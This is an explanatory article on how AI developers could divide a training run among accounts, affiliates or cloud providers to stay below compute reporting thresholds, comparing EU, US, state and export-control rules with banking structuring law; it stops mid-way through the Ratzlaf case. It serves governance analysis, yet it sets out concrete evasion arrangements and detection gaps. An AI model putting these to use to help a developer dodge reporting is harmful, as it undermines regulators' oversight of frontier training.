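# Splitting AI training runs across accounts and providers to stay below compute reporting thresholds

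## Reporting thresholds and the ways a training run can be divided

A compute reporting threshold is an amount of computation above which a company must tell a public authority about an AI model it is training, or about a customer who is using its machines. Governments have adopted such thresholds since 2023, on the reasoning that the most capable models have also taken the most computation to train. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists 10^26 operations in US Executive Order 14110 (in effect from October 2023 to January 2025), 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. These are thresholds for training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing regimes, finds none that imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a finished model.

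A developer that rents its chips might divide one large training run among several accounts, sister companies or rental firms so that no rental firm records a reportable amount. The developer could then stay below the threshold as long as nobody adds up the pieces. Whether this would work depends first on what counts toward the threshold and who has to do the counting.

### What a threshold counts

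Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a large body of data. This adjustment is arithmetic and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that speed, a single A100 would need about ten thousand years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

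The case for regulating by training compute rests on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors have tended to go with better performance at useful or dangerous tasks, and better performance with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they defend it only as a first filter. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check it without reading the developer's code or data. Because a 10^26 run costs about ten times as much as a 10^25 run, a compute threshold mostly burdens firms that can afford to comply.

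Training compute has become a weaker proxy for a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to models that gain ability from longer computation when answering and from training data generated by other models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might, with enough computation in use, become as powerful as one trained above it. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

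Some developers may be able to reach a given capability with less training compute. *Beyond Training* takes four techniques for doing this from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. Dividing a run is different because the developer still performs every operation that lawmakers meant to count, and changes only who can count them.

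### Who has to report

Most of the duties fall on the developer. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a model above the threshold, meaning the company behind the model, to notify the Commission. The US order likewise required developers to report their own large training runs. But *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a second duty in the same order, which applied to compute providers, the firms that rent out AI chips. They were to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model above the threshold. The Department of Commerce proposed rules to carry out this duty.

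Splitting makes little difference to a developer's own duty. The developer planned the run, pays for it and ends up with the model, so it knows the total whether one firm or five supplied the chips. If it keeps quiet about a total above the threshold, it is simply breaking the law. (Sister companies that each do a part, and each claim to be a separate developer, are a harder case, which turns on how a law defines its terms.)

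A compute provider can report only what it observes of its own customers, so a provider that supplied a fifth of the compute for a large run has nothing to report and has done nothing wrong. Splitting a run also makes the developer's own reporting duty harder to enforce. Heim and colleagues want providers' records to serve as a check on what developers declare, and a developer that splits its run removes the outside record that would have revealed its failure to report. No such record exists for a developer with its own data centres, and for that case Heim and colleagues turn to whistleblower schemes and direct inspection.

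### From chip-hours to operations

A developer can work out training compute from the design of its model. For language models, the usual rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) also uses this rule. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

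A compute provider normally knows neither number. It does know the bill. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, built their proposal on the fact that providers charge by the chip-hour, one chip rented for one hour, and can convert a customer's hours into operations:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

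Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute from either hardware use or the model's architecture, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

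A provider can rule out a reportable run without knowing what the customer did with the chips. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on any single job, so a customer whose total stays under the threshold cannot have done a reportable run on that account. This inference fails when a run is split across accounts, because each account's total covers only part of the run.

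A hypothetical training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be twice a reporting threshold of 10^26. An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. The run would therefore need about 5.85 million chip-days, or 58,500 rented chips for 100 days. If the developer divided the run equally among five providers, each would handle 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold.

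| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | Length of whole run | FLOP at each provider | Bill at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 58,500 | 100 | 100 days | 2 × 10^26 | $281–421 million |
| Five at the same time | 11,700 | 100 | 100 days | 4 × 10^25 | $56–84 million |
| Five in turn, full-size cluster | 58,500 | 20 | 100 days | 4 × 10^25 | $56–84 million |
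| Five in turn, smaller cluster | 11,700 | 100 | 500 days | 4 × 10^25 | $56–84 million |

These bills are calculated at an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, not a quoted market price. Heim and Koessler used $1.80 for an H100 in 2024, which they called "rather optimistic"; at that price each part would cost about $51 million. At any of these prices, each of the five providers would have a very large customer, probably with a negotiated contract, so splitting the run keeps the customer below the reporting threshold but doesn't make it inconspicuous.

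Compute estimates also depend on the assumed peak speed and utilisation. Heim and colleagues equate a 10^26 run with around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but at the peak speed used above, that fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A rule that relies on this conversion must specify both figures, or two providers with identical customers will reach different answers. Counting rented capacity at full peak speed would also catch more split runs. Each of the five parts would come to 10^26, right at the reporting threshold, so the developer would need a sixth provider. But every other customer's total would rise by the same factor of two and a half, even for customers who only run finished models.

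The number of providers a developer needs depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a run of 2 × 10^26 would need three. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers with enough capacity, and few such providers exist. That seems right for a run at ten times the threshold, but the argument is much less reassuring for a run at twice the threshold. It also assumes that each part goes to a different company. A developer able to open several accounts under different names at one provider would not need ten providers.

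### In sequence or in parallel

Writers on AI governance call this practice compute structuring, a term borrowed from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Structuring, which is an offence in itself, means breaking a larger sum into smaller transactions across days or accounts to avoid the report. Egan and Heim applied the term to computing in 2023, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still explains it by the same analogy. Seferis and Fist use the term more broadly, to include disguising a training job as another kind of work.

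Splitting a training run differs from splitting a bank deposit in two ways that help a regulator. Ten deposits of $9,000 can be made independently, but each part of a training run must either start from a partly trained model produced by another part or keep exchanging updates with it. Also, few customers order $56 million of computing, whereas $9,000 deposits are common at banks.

In a sequential split, the developer divides the run in time. The first provider's chips train the model for 20 days, the developer copies the partly trained model to the second provider, and training resumes there. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economically feasible form, since it changes the logistics but hardly changes the training itself. A run split into five parts requires four hand-overs. To finish in 100 days, however, the developer needs the full 58,500 chips from each provider.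 Each provider's total for the customer is small, but the customer uses compute at the same rate as in an undivided run. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate operations per second as well as total operations.

The developer can lower the rate by accepting delay. In the last row of the table, the same five parts run one after another on 11,700 chips each, and the whole run takes 500 days. That is within the roughly 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume is the longest a developer would tolerate, though they put the typical run at about 100 days.

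A parallel split divides the run among sites that train at the same time, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The sites must combine their updates as they train. Here both the total compute and the rate of computing at each provider fall to a fifth, and each provider needs only 11,700 chips, which more firms could supply. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, over connections much faster than the internet, so a parallel split across companies depends on low-communication methods, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible than before, but says it is uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it.

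A developer could in principle split the run into smaller parts. If a hundred equal parts ran in parallel, each would need only 585 chips for 100 days and cost $2.8 to $4.2 million, and a customer of that size would attract far less notice. But the developer would have to synchronize a hundred sites and manage a hundred contracts. It could also run some parts in parallel and others in sequence.

### Whose name is on the account

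In either form, one company may sign every contract, or the signatories may be affiliates, such as two subsidiaries of the same parent, or firms with no visible connection to each other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists together the possibilities that customers might break up workloads across "multiple cloud accounts, providers, or computing clusters", but different information would reveal each kind of split.

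If all five parts go to one provider under five accounts, the provider's billing system contains every number needed for the sum, but the provider may not know that the accounts belong together. If the accounts are all in one name, it only has to add up the amounts. If they belong to affiliates, it has to know who owns whom. If the firms look unrelated, it has to find the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls each of them. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a run spread over its own data centres. Egan and Heim think providers probably already have some defence against a single entity posing as several customers, because such customers also get round ordinary terms and conditions.

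When one named customer uses five providers, each provider knows who the customer is and would say so if an authority asked, but none knows about the other four contracts. The customer need not have lied to anyone, and it may have ordinary reasons for buying from several firms, such as price or a shortage of chips. No provider can calculate the customer's total, but a shared register of names and chip-hours would show that it is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Egan and Heim propose that providers exchange information for this purpose, though they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.

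A run split across five providers under five names is the hardest to detect, because a shared register and ownership checks each fail without the other. The register would contain five entries of 4 × 10^25 FLOP under five names, with no reason to add them together. A provider that investigated its customer's ownership would learn who controls one firm, but would have no second firm to compare it with. Someone has to combine ownership information with the compute amounts, or find traces of the training in the data that passes between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that providers might detect a parallel split by monitoring data volumes and network addresses, but that this will be difficult unless they share what they find. A sequential split leaves less to monitor because, in the example, the partly trained model is transferred only four times in 100 days.

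## What AI laws and proposals count together

As of December 2026, no law anywhere appears to require compute providers to report customers who pass a set number of FLOP. The US government proposed such a requirement in January 2024 but has not finalised it. The FLOP thresholds in force apply to developers, whose totals stay the same however many providers they use. Whether splitting would help a developer therefore depends mainly on whether a law counts operations by model, by company or by contract.

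The table below compares seven measures, three of which need introducing. The draft just mentioned, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. New York's RAISE Act is a state law for developers of the largest models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises that rule.

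| Measure and status | Who must act | What counts | Period | Affiliates | Amounts at other providers | Ban on avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | Company that markets the model | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | All training of the model | Not named; the count follows the model | Included | None specific |
| California SB 53: in force | Developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | First run plus the developer's later changes | Added for revenue only | Included | None specific |
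| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Close to California's | Close to California's | Included | None specific |
| US Executive Order 14110: revoked January 2025 | Developer; cloud provider with foreign customers | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Whole run | Not named | Included for developers only | None specific |
| Commerce proposal on models and clusters, September 2024: not finalised | US developer or cluster owner | Runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly reports, looking six months ahead | Not named | Included for training runs | None specific |
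| Commerce cloud proposal, January 2024: not finalised | US cloud provider and its foreign resellers | Training of a "large" model, with the figure left to later rules | Each transaction | Owners identified, amounts not added | Not included | Only for evading account bans |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026: in force | Chip supplier or data-centre operator, which needs a licence | Chip capacity equal to about 750 H100s | Capacity provided at one time | Subsidiaries covered through their ultimate parent | Only at linked data centres | General ban on evading export rules |

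### Laws that count a developer's total

The EU's AI Act counts computation per model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The preamble includes in this total computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data before release. The Act treats a company as a model's provider if it has others develop the model and then markets it under its own name. A parent company that assigned the five parts of the earlier example to five subsidiaries and then released the result would be the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold.

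Each of those five parts is also four times the EU threshold, so the developer would need at least twenty parts to bring each one down to 10^25.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines include a test for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Five sister companies could train a model in turn, each using the same amount of compute. If the test were applied mechanically, the second and third companies would become providers, because they add 100% and 50% to the compute already used. The fourth adds exactly a third and the fifth a quarter, so neither would. The Commission had independent firms in mind and would probably reject this reading from companies with a common plan. Still, a test based on shares becomes more lenient as the model grows, because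 each addition of the same size is a smaller fraction of the compute already used.

The Act has no clause specifically against splitting. However, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. This power could cover a model whose developer split training to stay below the threshold, provided someone notices how capable the model is.

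California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also adds up the stages of training. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by ending the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the rest of the training an update.

SB 53 is weaker on affiliates, which it counts when measuring revenue but doesn't mention in its compute test. The law defines affiliates by common control, and its heavier duties fall on a developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the compute test, a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. If five sister companies each contributed 4 × 10^25 operations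 to a model, the total of 2 × 10^26 would pass the threshold, but on a literal reading none of the five would be a frontier developer. California's attorney general could argue that the parent trained the model through its subsidiaries, and a court might well agree. The argument would be easier if the compute test also included the words "together with its affiliates."

SB 53 also provides little information about what is being trained at any moment. It doesn't require developers to give notice when a run crosses 10^26. They must publish information when they release a model and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, while the run in the example costs $281–421 million.

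New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in 2026. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's, so the same question about sister companies is likely to arise there. Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, also needs to be checked for whether later training counts toward the total and whether "affiliate" applies to compute or only to revenue.

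### What the revoked order would have missed

Executive Order 14110's duty for developers would have applied to a split run for the same reason that California's does. Its duty for cloud providers was narrower. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, it covered a foreign customer's model only if training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a very large cluster in a single data centre. A run divided among five companies' sites would not have met the second condition, even if all five providers had pooled their records.

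The order separately required owners of computing clusters to report them if the machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 Commerce proposed that US developers and cluster owners report quarterly on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The proposal raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre.

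Neither version of the cluster test would have been much use against splitting. At the 16-bit speed used in the earlier example, 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s. The full 58,500-chip cluster would fall short of that, and each 11,700-chip part would be nowhere near it. (A count at 8-bit precision, where the H100 is twice as fast, would catch the full cluster but still none of the parts.)

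President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalised either of its proposals.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The cloud proposal is the fullest attempt so far to draft a duty for providers. It applied to US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses it would use to access the service. The provider also had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers had to keep these records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

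If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the scheme did not apply. Such a customer could have split a training run among five US providers, and none of them would have had to report its part, however large.

A provider had to report on a foreign customer when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Department of Commerce borrowed that term from export law, where knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and where the government can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A covered transaction was one "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted or could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provider then had 15 days to report the identities of the customer and its ultimate owner, the number of operations the run would take, its start and end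 dates, and the chips it would use.

The draft contains no FLOP figure or aggregation rule, and it treats each contract separately. It left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which could in principle have included an aggregation rule. Under the words "could result", a provider that knew its contract was one part of a larger run might have had to report it, however small the part. But nothing in the draft required a provider to ask what its customer was buying elsewhere.

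The draft's treatment of avoidance is also limited. Its definition of "transaction" includes arrangements designed to evade § 7.307, which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or ban accounts for particular countries or persons, but not arrangements designed to evade the reporting rules in § 7.308. The draft also prohibits making false statements to the department or concealing material facts from it, whether directly or through someone else. A customer that lied to a provider about its plans might therefore break the rule, but one that signed five contracts and volunteered nothing probably would not.

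Resellers are a partial exception to the contract-by-contract approach. A US provider would have had to make its foreign resellers run the same identity checks and pass on their own reports of large training runs, and to cut off any reseller that persistently failed to comply. This would have kept foreign customers from escaping the scheme by renting American chips through a reseller. It would not have added together smaller amounts that a customer rented through two resellers, even if both resold the same provider's chips.

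The draft also encouraged cloud companies to join a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing, and membership counted in favour of a company seeking an exemption from the identity checks. This was the closest the draft came to pooling records, but the consortium was meant to detect malicious cyber activity, and the draft did not call for it to calculate anyone's total compute.

The Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed rule as of March 2025. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would have ordered the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The order would have been largely redundant if the department had finished its own rule.

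### The five-provider run under two texts

The difference is clearest if one foreign developer signs all five contracts in its own name. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of passing 10^26 operations, regardless of how many providers it uses.

Suppose Commerce had adopted the cloud proposal with the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and without the single-data-centre condition. Each of the five providers would have verified the developer's identity and owners and kept a file, but would have seen only 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. Law enforcement could have requested the files, but would have had no report to give it a reason to. Failing to make a required report would have carried a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $112–168 million for a part of this size, but the providers would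 not have been liable because no report was required.

If five affiliates sign the contracts instead, the outcome under the cloud proposal is the same, except that each file would list a different customer and, if the checks worked, the same ultimate owner. Under SB 53, the outcome becomes uncertain for the reason given above. Splitting among affiliates is the only arrangement in this example that weakens both kinds of law.

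### Counting chips instead of operations

The November 2026 rule arose from a different concern. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and that chip exports to Southeast Asia rose accordingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies getting round existing restrictions this way.

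The rule requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the number of bits in each operation, and the limit applies to the total for all the chips. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

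This limit is on capacity, so it applies regardless of how long a job runs or what it is for. Each part of the five-provider run would use 11,700 chips, more than fifteen times the limit. Using fewer chips for longer would be impractical, because the run would take about 21 years on 750 chips. If the rule had applied to all developers, splitting the run five ways would not have avoided it.

The earlier example with a hundred parallel parts needed only 585 chips at each site, which is under the limit. But BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", so the outcome depends on what that term covers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it includes digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A hundred sites training one model seem to fit that description, since they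 keep copies of the model and combine their updates, but BIS may have been thinking of data centres under common management. Under the same wording, data centres with no such link count separately, even if they serve the same customer.

The rule goes further than the 2024 proposal in examining who is behind a customer. It covers companies whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country and, according to Katten, customers that train or provide models for such companies. If a data centre won't supply information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. But checking whether a customer belongs to a restricted group is different from adding up everything the group rents. The published descriptions refer to capacity provided to "a company", so it is unclear whether two subsidiaries of one parent would share a single limit.

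The ban on avoidance is also broader, because the rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which already forbid any transaction or other action intended to evade them. A restricted company could therefore violate the regulations by dividing its rentals to stay below the limit.

The interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's legal basis may be contested. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it. BIS now says its rules have prohibited the practice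 since 2023.

The rule is mainly useful to compute reporting as a model, because it does not affect American or European developers and it produces licence applications rather than reports of training runs. Malaysia may soon collect related information from providers. The Vanguard USA reported in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which are also measures of capacity.

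A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) takes the capacity approach much further. It would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and would count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or networked to work together. A developer with 58,500 chips would have to spread them over more than 3,600 unconnected sites to avoid registering any. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The run in the example is 200 times that size, so it would be illegal whether or not anyone reported it. A drawback is that the registry would include many small clusters with no connection to frontier training. No government has adopted the draft.

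### Bills before Congress

The bill BIS had supported, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce control remote access to restricted chips by a "foreign person of concern", including any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. The Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), sets no compute threshold, contains no aggregation rule and requires no reports from providers. Commerce would have to write any such rules itself, and its power to do so would expire after ten years. The House passed its own version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and WilmerHale still called it "proposed" in mid-November.

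The more modest *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, was introduced in the House on June 30. US law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let these companies "voluntarily report" suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. But his co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it will require providers to verify who their users are. Gottheimer's January draft did contain such a requirement. Permission to report could still matter for split runs, because it would protect a provider that reported its suspicions about a customer whose own compute total was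 too small to trigger a reporting requirement, though it would not give the provider a way to find the rest of the run.

New federal law is most likely to come through the annual defence bill. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version already contained three bills on chips. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the MATCH Act targets allied sales of chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act targets exports of the chips themselves. Only the AI OVERWATCH Act directly concerns rented compute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised text that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Such a ban needs no aggregation rule, because the permitted amount is zero, but it would still depend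 on providers knowing who their customers are.

Negotiators had not settled the defence bill by December 1. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was meanwhile reworking the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill on AI developers whose new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The changes they list concern safety incidents, audits and AI systems that help to build new models. Any of these bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

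## How financial law treats transactions split to avoid reports

None of the AI laws that count FLOP specifically prohibits splitting a training run. US banking law has dealt with the same problem in cash transactions for decades, using two rules. An aggregation rule requires banks to add certain transactions together and compare the total with the reporting threshold. The offence of structuring applies to customers who split transactions to avoid a report.

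### The cash report and its threshold

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*) require a bank to report every deposit, withdrawal or other payment of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank files this currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers too, but the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) notes that the Treasury put the duty only on the institution. The cloud proposal of January 2024 likewise put its duty on the provider.

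The $10,000 threshold may soon rise. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30–24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). The threshold had not changed by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress he was working on increases. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that he also wants to give banks credit for how long they have known a customer.

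The Treasury can also lower the threshold for particular places and businesses, partly to prevent evasion. In March 2025 it ordered some money services businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions above $200. Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025) describes that September's order, which raised the threshold to $1,000. An AI regulator with a similar power could temporarily lower a compute threshold if it suspected that customers were splitting runs among certain providers.

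### When a bank must add transactions together

Under the aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313 (eCFR, *Aggregation*), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in a single business day. It must add up cash paid in separately from cash taken out.

The knowledge condition matters most for a customer who spreads transactions around. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, so a customer who deposits $6,000 at each of two branches does not avoid a report if the bank knows about both deposits. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies the same reasoning to agents. A customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to report $14,000.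 If the customer had used two unconnected companies, neither would have had to report.

Casinos face a stricter rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* treats a casino as knowing whatever any employee learns on the job, including from examining its books and records, so the casino can't easily claim ignorance of a total that its own staff have worked out.

The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person at the counter and the person whose money it is. If someone deposits $5,000 into a personal account and later that day $6,000 into an employer's account, a bank that knows the same person made both deposits must report $11,000. The words also cover several couriers who each deposit part of one person's cash, provided the bank knows who they are working for.

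The one-day window makes the rule easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Deposits of $9,900 each on Monday and Wednesday don't count together. A similar but less rigid rule for ordinary businesses, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000 received in a trade or business* (2013), covers more than $10,000 in cash received in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". Payments more than a day apart can count as related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series. A car dealer who takes $8,000 this week and $8,000 next week for the same car has to add the payments together.

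### Companies with the same owner

A customer can also spread cash among several companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (FIN-2012-G001, 2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, and not to add their transactions together solely because they have a common owner.

A bank can use information it obtains in the ordinary course of business to overturn the presumption that two companies are independent. FinCEN's examples are businesses that share both staff and an address, a business that repeatedly pays another's expenses, and an owner who repeatedly pays personal bills from a business account. Once a bank concludes that two companies are not independent, it must add their transactions together from then on. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports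 $11,000 and names both.

In an earlier ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), FinCEN found enough evidence for a bank to treat three businesses as one person. The same man owned all three, which sold and serviced cash machines, and each had its own tax number and bank account. When one account was short, employees withdrew money from the others, and the employees of all three businesses were paid from a single account.

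This approach spares banks from reporting every restaurant owner who has three restaurants, but a careful owner can give each company separate staff and accounts, and the bank will keep treating them as unrelated. Banks do have to ask who owns each company. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*, they must identify anyone who holds 25% or more of a company that opens an account, plus one person who runs it, though they may rely on what the customer tells them unless they have reason to doubt it. They can no longer expect to check a domestic company's answers against a complete federal register. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN.

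### Structuring as a crime

For its first sixteen years, the Bank Secrecy Act had a reporting threshold but no specific ban on splitting transactions to stay below it. American courts had long allowed people to avoid a threshold in this way when no law forbade it. In 1873, for example, the Supreme Court wrote that someone who owed $20 could lawfully pay with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more.

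Before 1986, prosecutors could punish people for splitting cash transactions to avoid reports only under general laws against concealing facts from the government or causing someone else to commit an offence. Some appeals courts accepted this. In one 1983 case, the defendant had turned about $185,200 into some 21 cashier's checks, each under $10,000 and some in false names. He argued that he had no duty to report anything, and the court rejected his argument. Other courts held that customers had no duty to refrain from splitting transactions. Congress resolved the disagreement that year by making such splitting, known as structuring, an offence in its own right.

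AI law is now roughly where banking law was before 1986. A prosecutor could try to use general laws against a developer that split a training run, but if the developer had not lied, a court might well find that it had done nothing illegal.

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it an offence to structure a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions" for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements. It also prohibits attempting to structure a transaction, helping someone else do so, and causing a bank to file a false report or fail to file one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or engaged in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

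According to the regulatory definition quoted in *Appendix G* of the FFIEC manual for federal bank examiners, a person can structure transactions alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. A bank customer can therefore be guilty even if the total never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The Senate committee that considered the 1986 law gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks at different banks so that neither bank will report the cash. A person who splits $2,000 into four payments of $500 commits no offence, because nobody would have had to report the $2,000.

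### Ratzlaf v. United States

The offence depends on the customer's purpose, and in 1994 the Supreme Court had to decide how much the customer must also know about the law. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks told him that they also had to report large cash transactions. Ratzlaf then bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks. When he and his wife tried to buy two checks at one bank and learned that it would file a report, they cancelled the purchase.

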